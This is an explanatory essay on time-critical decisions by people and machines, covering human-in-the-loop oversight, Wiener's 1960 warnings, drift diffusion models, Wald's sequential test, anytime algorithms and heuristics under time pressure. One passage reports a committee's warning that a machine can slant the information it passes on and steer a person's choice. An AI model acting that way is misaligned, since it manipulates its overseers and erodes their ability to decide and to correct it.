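# Time-critical decisions: how people and machines trade judgement for speed

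## What makes a decision time-critical

A decision is time-critical when whoever makes it must act before they could think it through carefully. Air traffic controllers face such decisions when two aircraft converge, as do missile-defence crews and officers reading a nuclear early-warning screen. Psychologists study what people do at such moments, and computer scientists write programs that must answer by a deadline. Armed forces and aviation authorities must decide how much of the work to leave to machines. Machines are faster than people at many tasks, but they need instructions that people wrote earlier, usually without knowing the case at hand.

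### Time available and time required

Whether a decision is time-critical depends on two quantities. The *time available* runs from when a problem can first be noticed to the last moment when action can help. The *time required* is how long a given person or machine needs to reach and carry out a decision by a given method.

Two airliners at the same height are flying straight at each other at 450 knots each (a knot is one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, per hour). The gap closes at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute, so when they are 10 nautical miles apart, 40 seconds remain. Other steps use up most of that time, and the controller has only the rest to think. The lengths of the steps in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic.

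| Step | Assumed length | Time to collision afterwards | Distance apart afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict becomes visible | – | 40 s | 10 miles |
| Controller notices it | 10 s | 30 s | 7.5 miles |
| Controller decides | 8 s | 22 s | 5.5 miles |
| Controller speaks to a pilot | 5 s | 17 s | 4.25 miles |
| Pilot reacts | 5 s | 12 s | 3 miles |
| Aircraft moves clear | 10 s | 2 s | 0.5 miles |

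Nobody can think an airliner through a climb any faster, so the aircraft's ten seconds come off the time available, which is 30 seconds. The other steps make up the time required, 28 seconds, and only eight of those go on deciding. (Collision-avoidance equipment on board warns the pilots directly and so cuts the controller out of the chain.)

Suppose the controller wants to compare a climb with a turn, check the traffic on either side and ask both crews about the weather. That might take a minute, and the aircraft would collide first. Applying a practised rule, such as sending one aircraft down and holding the other level, might take three seconds. If the controller had spotted the same conflict at 60 miles, there would have been four minutes, enough for the comparison. So whether a decision is time-critical depends on the method of deciding. The usual standard is careful deliberation, so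 a decision counts as time-critical if deliberating carefully would take longer than the time available, even if a quicker method would fit.

The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), a chapter on how people and machines work together, describes the standard version of careful deliberation. The decision-maker lists the possible actions, estimates how probable each outcome is under each action, puts a value on the outcomes and picks the action with the best prospects. Often the best first step is to gather more information, but that takes time and is worthwhile only if the information could change the choice. The chapter recommends this slow procedure for complex, high-stakes decisions and fast intuition for many others. Time-critical decisions are difficult because the stakes often call for the slow procedure but the deadline rules it out.

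Some decisions barely need deliberation at any speed, because a rule already fixes what matters. Others need *judgement*, which here means weighing considerations whose importance no rule has fixed in advance. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, an essay on the ethics of automated speed, gives an example of each. A driver who exceeds the speed limit even for a moment is liable to a ticket, so a single speed reading is enough to decide the case. A social media post that looks like a death threat is harder to assess, because later posts may show that the sender was shouting at a friend who had just lured him to a surprise party. A moderator who ruled on the post within a second would have ruled before that evidence existed, and a faster computer would not have helped. Susser concedes that waiting does not always help either, since friends often leave the context unstated. Still, when a decision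 depends on evidence that has yet to arrive, faster processing cannot shorten the wait for it.

### Short deadlines and high rates

"Time pressure" can refer to two different problems. One is a short deadline on a single decision, as in the head-on encounter. The other arises when each decision is easy but the next arrives before the last is finished. A controller with thirty aircraft on the screen faces this problem when each needs a routine instruction in the next few minutes. The pressure then depends on the *judgement rate*, the number of decisions needing judgement that arrive per minute.

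Short deadlines and high decision rates need different remedies. A second controller can take fifteen of the thirty aircraft but cannot extend the 40 seconds. Earlier warning helps with a short deadline but does little about a high rate, and may even raise it if looking further ahead turns up more conflicts that would have resolved themselves. The two problems also worsen each other. A decision loses available time while it waits in a queue, so a high rate turns easy decisions into urgent ones. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, whose work Susser summarises, describes governments as having both problems at once, with more decisions to make and less time to make them.

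"Speed" is just as loose a word when people apply it to machines. Susser separates four things it can mean:

- *Duration* is how long a system takes to reach a judgement. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk posed by criminal defendants, turns the answers to a long questionnaire into a score instantly.
- *Timing* is the point at which a system intervenes in the activity it evaluates. A moderation program could act before a post appears, or after the conversation around it has developed.
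- *Frequency* is how often the system evaluates.
- *Lived time* is how people experience the system's speed.

Deadline and rate problems are connected, as Susser points out, because the shorter each evaluation is, the more of them fit into an hour. This causes a good deal of trouble in practice. If a program cuts an assessment from an hour to a second, it removes the deadline problem for that assessment. But it can also now produce 3,600 assessments an hour, and if a person is supposed to check them, that person has a new rate problem.

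### Four responses

When a decision needs more time than is available, people can *simplify* by using less information, coarser categories or an easier rule, while still tracking what matters most. The controller's practised rule is one such simplification, and it is a good one if the air below is clear.

They can also *break down*, meaning that the response no longer depends on the situation. The controller freezes, fixes on one reading of the screen and ignores everything that contradicts it, or picks an instruction more or less at random. Breakdown and simplification can look alike from the outside, since each may produce a quick answer from little information. We can tell them apart by asking what the controller would have done in a slightly different case. For example, a controller who sent one of the pair down was simplifying if they would have changed that instruction had a third aircraft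 been flying just below.

A third possibility is to *hand over* the decision to something faster, usually a machine, though machines under a deadline also have to simplify. Institutions also hand decisions to faster people. The political theorist William Scheuerman, in Susser's summary, argues that as the world speeds up, power shifts from legislatures to executives because people associate the executive with quick action.

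People can also gain time by noticing the problem earlier, slowing the rate at which problems arrive, or making the first step reversible so that the real decision comes later. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes how the reversible step disappeared when missiles replaced nuclear bombers. A president who ordered bombers into the air had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, the president had a few minutes to make an equally grave decision, and nobody could recall a missile after launch. Susser is more hopeful and argues that people largely control how fast their technologies make things go, so they can decide where speed is worth having.

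### In the loop, on the loop, and in advance

People can hand over a decision to a machine to different degrees. A machine with a person *in the loop* acts only if that person approves, while one with a person *on the loop* acts unless the person stops it. If the person runs out of time, the machine acts only if the person is on the loop. Which arrangement is safer depends on the case, because doing nothing is a good default for a doubtful airstrike but a dangerous one when two airliners are converging.

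With *pre-authorisation*, people decide in advance the conditions under which a machine may act alone, and they can deliberate over those conditions for months. The National Research Council chapter uses the guarding of a building as an example. In a simple system, cameras record and guards decide everything. In a more elaborate one, software picks out intruders and may sound alarms or switch on lights by itself. Guards who find that the software mistakes dogs for people might pre-authorise only harmless actions. If it could report its confidence accurately, they might pre-authorise more actions above some confidence threshold. The council's committee also asked whether any circumstance would justify letting a machine "pull a trigger" with no human in the loop, and assumed in 2014 that people would keep such decisions for the foreseeable future.

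But a person in the loop is not always in control. If the two airliners are six miles apart, and a machine detects the conflict and proposes an instruction at once, twenty-four seconds remain. On the assumptions in the table, the radio call, the pilot and the aircraft need twenty of them. That leaves the controller four seconds to read, judge and approve the proposal, and no time to work out a better one. This is *nominal approval*, a human sign-off given without the time, information or power to reach a different answer. Good information can be missing as well as time. The committee warned that a machine with no authority to act can still slant the information it passes on, and so lead a person to a choice that better information would have prevented.

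### Two essays from 1960

The worry that machines would act too fast for people to supervise them is about as old as computing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but possibly only after it had finished its task, when criticism no longer did any good. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but too late to avoid hitting it.

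Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough, because human control works by feedback and people need information to know when to use the switch. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because no signals arrive about where the limbs are. Someone supervising a machine that takes in data too fast to follow may not know, "until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener described this basic weakness of a person on the loop decades before drones.

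Wiener concludes that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they want. The essay's grimmest example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the nation does not survive. A milder example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier and is bankrupted by unsaleable stock. The owner had months to intervene, but the factory was still dangerous because the feedback took even longer to arrive.

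Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers-playing program was one of the learning machines in question, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are ones the programmer specified in advance or follow from those by the programmer's rules. This is a fair answer to Wiener's talk of machines rising against their masters, but not to his argument about time. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner specified. If everything a machine does comes from instructions people gave beforehand, those instructions have to be right beforehand, as Wiener concluded. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" and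 pointed to the large good that computers had done, which is true but does not address the point about timing.

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, had nearly the opposite complaint in "Man-Computer Symbiosis", also from 1960. He thought computers were too slow to help anyone in a hurry. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets a turn on the machine next week. The calculation takes less than a minute, but by then the battle is long over. Nearly all the time went into getting the problem into the machine, so a faster processor would have saved almost no time. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on a problem together while it was still unfolding.

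In the same essay, excerpted in *Dead Media Beat* (2012), Licklider objects to relying on instructions written beforehand. He observes that a conventional program halts when an unforeseen alternative arises and must wait for someone to extend it. Many problems that people could in principle think through in advance are very difficult to solve that way, and are easier to solve by guided trial and error. Anyone who pre-authorises a machine faces this difficulty. They have months to deliberate calmly, but they have to imagine the emergency, and the person on duty when it comes can see things they did not think of.

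## Why faster decisions are less accurate

For any given method, deciding sooner means more errors. This is called the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. Suppose a radar operator has to say whether a faint track is climbing or descending, and each sweep of the antenna gives a hint that is right 55% of the time. The operator can keep a tally, adding one for every "climbing" hint and subtracting one for every "descending" hint, and answer when one side is far enough ahead. Answering at a lead of 5 takes 23 sweeps on average and gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. Waiting for a lead of 10 takes 76 sweeps on average and reduces the error rate to 12%.

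### Adding up noisy evidence

Psychologists describe quick choices between two options with a smooth version of this tally, the drift diffusion model. Evidence starts at zero and builds up towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, the drift. Noise of size *s* pushes it up and down along the way. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, at plus *a* for one answer or minus *a* for the other, and errs when noise carries the total to the wrong threshold first. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two formulas that follow from this:

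error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

With *v* and *s* both set to 1, one unit of time corresponds to about 100 radar sweeps. The last column shows how long an operator would need to reach the same accuracy if they fixed the viewing time in advance.

| Threshold *a* | Lead in the radar example | Errors | Mean decision time | Fixed look, same accuracy |
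|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 27% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 12% | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 20 | 2% | 1.93 | 4.40 |

The more accurate decisions already are, the more time it takes to improve them further. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points and adds about half a unit of time, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the error rate by only 10 more points and adds more than one unit.

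In these formulas, difficulty and hurry have different effects. If the hints get weaker, so that *v* drops to 0.5 while the threshold stays at 1, errors rise from 12% to 27% and the average decision time rises from 0.76 to 0.92. Lowering the threshold to save time also increases errors, but it makes decisions faster. Neither formula includes the time needed to see the screen or press a button, which a lower threshold can't shorten.

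Some evidence suggests that brains do something like this. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) describes recordings from monkeys that watched flickering dots and moved their eyes to show which way some of the dots were drifting. Activity in neurons that control eye movements rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and reached the same level just before each response. The model also fits choices from memory and choices between goods. But it was built for choices between two options, and the experiments mostly concern decisions that take about a second and have a known right answer. An officer who must weigh a radar track against the political situation faces a less clearly defined decision.

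### Wald's test and the choice of threshold

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a procedure that uses this kind of tally to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. George Barnard developed the theory independently. The tester works out how much more likely each observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, multiplies these ratios together, and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit.

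In the radar example, a "climbing" hint is 55/45, or 1.22, times as likely if the aircraft really is climbing. With a lead of 10 hints, multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% confidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the operator's tally. Bogacz and colleagues explain that Wald's test becomes the drift diffusion model when observations arrive continuously.

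Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The table shows how much time this saves. Someone who decides in advance how long to look needs 1.39 units to get errors down to 12%, nearly twice the average for someone who stops when the evidence is good enough, because they look at the obvious cases for as long as the doubtful ones.

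The proof does not show how accurate a decision needs to be. When decisions arrive one after another, a high threshold also leaves the operator time for fewer of them. Suppose that only correct answers count and that there is a pause of 100 sweeps between tracks. A lead of 5 then yields about 5.9 correct answers per 1,000 sweeps, against 5.0 for a lead of 10. If the pause is 500 sweeps, the lead of 10 yields more, because deciding sooner shortens each cycle by only a small fraction.

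Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, summarise earlier experiments in which people started with too cautious a threshold and lowered it with practice. Some of that caution may be sensible for someone unsure of the best threshold, because setting it somewhat too high loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount.

### What a deadline changes

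Wald's test is fast on average, but any single case can take a long time if the tally stays near zero, which is a serious problem when there is a deadline. If the operator has one sweep left and a lead of 3, they cannot reach a lead of 10, so waiting for it means giving no answer.

Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that the best threshold, the level of confidence needed to answer, falls as time passes. Their model sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and adds a small penalty for each moment of delay and a larger one for missing the deadline. At every moment the decision-maker compares the expected penalty of answering now with that of continuing. More evidence is worth the delay only if the decision-maker is unsure enough which of the two answers is right. As the deadline approaches, continuing becomes riskier, so the range of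 uncertainty that justifies it narrows until the decision-maker should answer with whatever evidence there is. People who are unsure exactly when the deadline falls should start lowering their threshold earlier.

The proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as giving a wrong answer. A pure guess is wrong half the time, so if missing the deadline were less bad than that, not answering could be better than guessing. The argument for guessing at the last moment therefore applies to converging airliners but may not apply to a doubtful airstrike.

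*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016) tested how people respond to a deadline. Twenty-one people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, sometimes at their own pace and sometimes with a limit of 1.4 seconds. The penalty for missing the limit was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the deadline, the median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. People took longer than 1.4 seconds on 39% of trials at their own pace, but almost never under the deadline.

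The researchers compared early answers with late ones to find out whether the threshold fell during each decision. If the threshold is constant and the problems are equally hard, late answers rest on as much evidence as early ones and should be just as accurate. Under the deadline, late answers were much less accurate than early ones, and the fitted accuracy curve fell to 50.4%, about chance, at the 1.4-second limit. Even the best-timed answers were less accurate than those given at leisure, so people had apparently also started with a lower threshold. They lowered it gradually during each decision, although keeping it nearly level and then dropping it steeply near the end would have been the most profitable policy.

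Karşılar and colleagues had run a similar experiment with limits of 0.8 and 1 second, but got a different result. The ten people they analysed became faster and less accurate, but the accuracy of their later answers declined only slightly and did not fall to chance. Constant thresholds could explain this decline, because trials with weak evidence tend to be both slow and wrong. The researchers suggest that such short decisions leave no time to adjust the threshold partway through. But their deadlines also put little pressure on people. In the untimed blocks of the same sessions, only 9% of answers took longer than 0.8 seconds, and missing a deadline lost no more money than a wrong answer did. I expect people to lower their threshold mid-decision mainly when they would otherwise often miss the deadline and missing it is expensive.

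Two newer experiments fit that reading fairly well. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, gave four trained people hidden deadlines on half the trials. A trial that passed its deadline ended, just as trials did when someone blinked. All four people sped up, by about a third when the dots had no overall direction and by 9% when the direction was clearest. Their estimated thresholds already fell with time before the deadlines were introduced, and fell more steeply afterwards. Because difficulty varied, a falling threshold makes sense even without a deadline, since a decision that has already taken a long time is probably a hard one where looking longer will gain little.

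Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, made the tally of evidence visible. Players watched a cartoon pigeon wander between two piles of seed and chose left or right, so the pigeon's position when they chose showed their threshold. Individual decisions had no deadline, but each block had a fixed number of steps. Thresholds stayed nearly level, declining slightly. Players raised them when a wrong answer began to cost four coins instead of nothing.

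Researchers still disagree about how common falling thresholds are. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, complained that many studies supporting falling thresholds never compared the rival models quantitatively, and Krajbich still lists the question as open. There is much less doubt that people under time pressure decide with less evidence overall.

### More options take longer

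Most emergencies offer more than two responses. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick found that reaction time rises with the number of equally likely options, but by a constant amount for each doubling:

reaction time = *t*₀ + *b* × log₂(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of options, *t*₀ is the time needed when there is only one, and *b* is the time added by each doubling. If *b* is 0.15 seconds, going from two options to four adds 0.15 seconds, and so does going from four to eight. Under the accumulation model, one reason may be that more options give noise more chances to carry a wrong one over its threshold, so the person needs more evidence to stay equally accurate.

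Hick's law has important exceptions. Hanover College's *Factors Effecting Choice Reaction Time* contrasts Hick's result with that of G. H. Mowbray, who found that reaction time did not increase with the number of options. Practice explains part of the difference. In 1959 Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades had one person make about 45,000 responses, after which choosing among four options took no longer than choosing between two. The match between signal and response also matters. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) reports that the time to start an eye movement towards a target does not depend on the number of possible targets. A well-drilled crew with sensibly arranged controls may therefore lose little time by having several responses available, at least in the emergencies it has practised.

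### Programs that can stop at any moment

The same trade-off applies to computer programs. A conventional program that needs ten seconds gives no answer if it is stopped after nine. In 1988 the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that can be stopped at any moment and returns the best answer found so far. A route planner for ambulances might find a usable route within a second and use any remaining time to look for shorter ones.

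The designers of such a program need its *performance profile* to plan around it. This is a curve that shows the expected quality of the answer after each amount of running time, and they can estimate it by running the program on many sample problems. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, as accuracy does in the table above.

Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed much of the later theory, distinguished programs that anyone can interrupt without notice from "contract" programs, which need to know their time limit at the start. A contract program can plan its work better but may have nothing useful to show if the deadline moves forward. Zilberstein and Stuart Russell found a simple remedy, which is to run it repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. If the interruption comes just before the 8-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the answer from the 4-second run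 is ready. Protection against surprise thus costs at most about a factor of four in time. (A cap on how long a language model may reason is also a limit of this kind.)

Without a deadline, the program needs a rule for when to stop. Eric Horvitz, and separately Russell and Eric Wefald, worked one out in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The program should continue only while the expected gain from another step of computation exceeds the loss from the delay. Suppose that extending the ambulance planner's work from one second to two should shorten the drive by 40 seconds, a third second by 10, a fourth by 2 and a fifth by half a second. Each second of planning delays the ambulance by a second, so the planner should stop after four.

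The calculation behind this rule has to cover the best way of continuing, which may involve more than one further observation. If the radar operator has a lead of 1, one more sweep can bring it to 2 or to 0. Neither gives a reason to switch answers, so that sweep alone cannot improve the decision. An operator who considered only the next sweep would always stop at a lead of 1 and be wrong 45% of the time. However, several more sweeps together may well reverse the answer. Frazier and Yu's calculation takes this into account by working backwards from the deadline.

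Working out the value of more thinking also takes time. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, note that fully weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each method would usually take longer than using the most accurate one. They propose that people learn from experience to predict, from a problem's visible features, how well each method will do and how long it will take. On this account, people then pick the method with the best expected result after a deduction for the time it will take.

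### Changing the method

The speed-accuracy trade-off describes only how accuracy changes when someone uses one method for a longer or shorter time. Each method has its own curve of accuracy against time, and these curves can cross, so the method that is more accurate under a short deadline may be less accurate under a longer one.

Suppose the radar operator has a second, more careful method that takes 100 sweeps to set up, after which each hint is right 60% of the time instead of 55%. If the deadline comes after 120 sweeps, the careful method has had only 20 sweeps to collect hints and gives the right answer about 81% of the time. The crude tally, started at once, is right about 84% of the time after 100 sweeps. With 300 sweeps available, the careful method is right 99.8% of the time and the crude tally 96%. The two methods are equally accurate at about 133 sweeps, so an operator with less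 time than that should use the crude tally.

This makes experiments on time pressure harder to interpret, because people who get faster and make more errors may have lowered their threshold or switched to a cruder rule. The psychologist Allen Newell argued that very short tasks largely avoid the problem, since there are fewer ways to respond in half a second than in five seconds. Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009), in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, accept his basic point but think he underestimated how much people's strategies vary even at that speed. A controller or a missile crew may have minutes, which leaves far more room to change method.

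## How people simplify a problem when time runs short

James G. Miller noticed that biologists and psychologists kept rediscovering the same curve under different names. As information arrives faster, output at first keeps pace, then levels off, and finally falls. Miller (1960) argued in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* that nerve cells, individuals and groups all follow this curve and cope with overload in similar ways.

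### Miller's overload curve

Suppose an emergency dispatcher can handle four calls a minute. At two calls a minute, every caller gets help, and at six, only four do. At ten, the dispatcher keeps interrupting calls to answer new ones, loses track of the unfinished calls and may handle only three.

Taylor (1971) reviewed the evidence for this curve in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*. In a 1957 experiment, people responded to numerals projected on a screen. As the numerals came faster, people made more errors, and the amount of information they correctly passed on levelled off and then declined. Something similar happened at the American Stock Exchange in 1959, when orders suddenly quadrupled and the system for handling them eventually broke down.

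The evidence from single cells is less clear-cut. One cat's motor neuron responded to every electrical pulse at 28 pulses a second, every second pulse at 42, every third at 61 and every fourth at 91. At the last three rates, it responded about 21, 20 and 23 times a second. Output fell below its peak but then stayed roughly level, whereas Miller expected it to sink towards zero.

Miller listed seven *adjustment processes* that let output decline gradually instead of collapsing.

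| Process | What the dispatcher might do | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Take medical calls and ignore noise complaints | Simplification |
| Approximation | Sort calls into "urgent" and "can wait" instead of five grades | Simplification |
| Queuing | Put callers on hold until a quieter moment | Delay |
| Multiple channels | Pass half the calls to a colleague | Extra capacity |
| Omission | Let some calls ring, whatever they are about | Failure |
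| Error | Send a crew to the wrong street and not correct it | Failure |
| Escape | Take off the headset and leave | Failure |

Filtering and omission both leave calls unanswered, but a dispatcher who filters would still answer a call about a heart attack. Queuing works if a lull comes soon enough, but a caller whose house is on fire cannot wait for one, so under a deadline queuing can turn into omission. The failures at the bottom of the table are closely linked to stress and loss of control.

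Miller attributed the levelling-off to people's limited *channel capacity*. The term comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures information in bits. A choice between two equally likely signals carries one bit. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry messages with as few errors as the sender likes, provided the sender uses the best possible code. Miller estimated human capacity at between 6 and 40 bits a second.

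The psychologist Donald Laming objected in 1968 that the experiments could not have measured capacity in Shannon's sense. Reaching Shannon's limit may require the sender to wait for a long series of signals and encode them together before transmitting any. In the experiments, people had to answer each signal before the next one came, and the experimenter had already fixed the code by choosing the display. Extra delay does not seem to help people anyway. Laming's later critique, *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010), reports a task in which sailors scored 100% when responding to the current signal but only 55% when responding to the signal from three steps back, presumably because they had to remember it.

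Laming added that results like Mowbray's, in which extra options did not slow practised people down, would imply an infinite capacity if taken literally. Despite his objection, Miller's curve still holds as a description, since people do get worse when signals come too fast. But nobody can work out when the dispatcher will fail by looking up a human limit in bits per second, because the point of failure depends on the task, on practice and on the method the dispatcher is using.

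### Ten rules and a limited number of steps

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, tested how well different decision methods work when time is short. They programmed a computer to choose among options by ten rules and then limited the number of steps each rule could take. Every problem had two, five or eight options, and every option had a score on each of two, five or eight attributes, some more important than others. Most of the rules are *heuristics*, which are designed to use only part of this information.

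The researchers counted effort in *elementary operations*. These include reading a score, comparing two scores, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. They measured accuracy by comparing the option a rule picked with the best one and with a random pick:

relative accuracy = (value of the option picked − value of a random pick) / (value of the best option − value of a random pick)

If the best option is worth 80, a random pick is worth 50 on average, and the rule picks an option worth 71, the rule's relative accuracy is (71 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.7.

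The figures in the table are averages over four kinds of problem. The problems differed in whether the attributes were about equally important or one or two mattered far more than the rest, and in whether any option could be worse than another in every respect.

| Rule | How it chooses | Operations, no limit | Accuracy, no limit | Accuracy, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | Multiplies each score by the attribute's importance and takes the highest total | 160 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
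| Equal weights | Adds up the scores and ignores importance | 85 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Elimination by aspects | Drops options below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then on the next, until one is left | 85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Lexicographic | Takes the option with the best score on the most important attribute | 60 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Lexicographic with near-ties | Does the same, but goes on to the next attribute if the top scores are close | 79 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
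| Majority | Compares options in pairs and keeps the one that wins on more attributes | 144 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Satisficing | Takes the first option that passes a cutoff on every attribute | 55 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Elimination, then weighted adding | Cuts the list to three or fewer, then adds up weighted scores | 104 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Elimination, then majority | Cuts the list to three or fewer, then compares pairs | 88 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
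| Random | Picks any option | – | 0 | 0 |

The researchers called a limit of 50 operations severe time pressure. It cut the average accuracy of weighted adding from 1 to 0.23, and to 0.12 in the hardest kind of problem, where the attributes were about equally important and no option was plainly inferior. Elimination by aspects, a rule that the psychologist Amos Tversky had described in 1972, slipped only from 0.61 to 0.56. (The paper's text gives the starting figure as 0.69, but in its tables that is the average under mild pressure.)

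Weighted adding does poorly when time is short because it evaluates each option fully before starting on the next. Two options with two attributes take about 28 operations, so the limit on operations makes no difference, but eight options with eight attributes take 400. When the operations ran out, the program chose the best option it had evaluated, and it had not examined most of the others. Elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule check every option on one attribute before moving to another. With little time, some information about all the options is usually more useful than full information about two of them.

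No shortcut was best in every condition. Under severe pressure, the lexicographic rule did about as well as elimination by aspects, and equal weights beat both, scoring 0.72, when the attributes were about equally important and some options could be plainly inferior. The simulation assumes that every operation takes the same time, although most people take longer to multiply than to read a number. More realistic timings would probably make weighted adding look even worse under pressure.

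### A choice stopped halfway

Suppose an ambulance crew has to choose among four hospitals. Each hospital has a score from 0 to 10 on each of three attributes, and the percentages show how much each attribute matters. The crew has time to look up only six of the twelve scores.

| Hospital | Nearness (50%) | Specialist cover (30%) | Free beds (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5.8 |
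| East | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 |
| South | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.9 |
| West | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6.4 |

If the crew uses weighted adding and starts at the top, it looks up everything about North and East and drives to North, the third-best choice. If it uses elimination by aspects with a cutoff of 5, it first looks up four scores, one for how near each hospital is, and rules out North and East. It uses the last two lookups to check specialist cover, rules out West, and drives to South, the best choice. With the lexicographic rule, the crew would have driven to West, the second-best choice, after looking up only four scores.

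The order of the table put weighted adding at a disadvantage, since a crew that looked up two hospitals at random would include South half the time. But elimination can reject the best hospital whatever the order. If North scored 4, 10 and 10, its total would be 7.0, the highest of the four, but a crew using elimination would still reject it for being too far away, even with unlimited time.

### What people look at when they have 15 seconds

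An adaptive decision-maker would change rules as the deadline got shorter. To test whether people do, Payne and colleagues recorded which pieces of information people looked at, and in what order. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among sets of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes with payoffs of up to $9.99, and the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end. The computer hid every probability and payoff behind a box that opened only while the cursor was on it. Students saw each set once with no time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds. People in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds without a limit.

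Under the time limit, the students opened 17 boxes on average instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They were also slightly more selective, spending 40% of their time on the most likely outcome instead of 37%.

The evidence that the students changed rules is weaker. The researchers scored each person's search from +1, for someone who always moved between facts about the same gamble, to −1, for someone who always compared different gambles on the same outcome. Under the time limit, the average fell only from −0.22 to −0.28, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Students also divided their time less evenly among the attributes, which fits a change to a simpler rule. But the gambles themselves had a much larger effect on the average score, which fell from −0.12 to −0.37 when some outcomes were far more likely than others.

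The students also had to learn how to handle the deadline. In the first half of the session, it cut their relative accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without the deadline and 0.63 with it. So about ten timed problems were enough practice for them to choose as well in 15 seconds as they did with no time limit, but people in a real emergency rarely get that much practice.

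Payne and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten other students with a limit of 25 seconds. These students worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but their search pattern did not change. The researchers suggested that people respond to time pressure in a fixed order, first speeding up, then filtering, and changing rules only if that is not enough. Two small groups of students are weak evidence for such a general claim. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe earlier research in which people who sped up more tended to filter less. This suggests that people use speeding up and filtering more as alternatives than as successive steps.

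### When people fail to adapt

Some decisions have no fixed deadline, but the reward shrinks with every moment of delay. *When time is money* (1996), a later study by Payne, Bettman and Mary Frances Luce, tested people under this kind of pressure. Participants generally adapted well, but those told to put accuracy first made choices with a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort. Their extra care apparently lost them more through delay than it gained through better choices.

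People may also be too busy to work out which method suits the situation. The psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had people play a stock-market game in which a simple rule called *take-the-best* paid slightly more than weighing all the information. A player using the rule compares the options on one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, and decides by the first one on which they differ. About 60% of players used take-the-best when they could concentrate on the game, but only 26% did among those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. The rest went on weighing all the information. Counting had apparently made it harder to discover that the simple rule paid better.

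In a later experiment, Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs after 80 rounds, so that players would have done better with a different rule. Most kept the rule they were used to, even after a hint. Neither experiment set a deadline, but many emergencies combine a sudden change with heavy distraction. Someone in that position may well stick with their existing method, whether or not it is simple.

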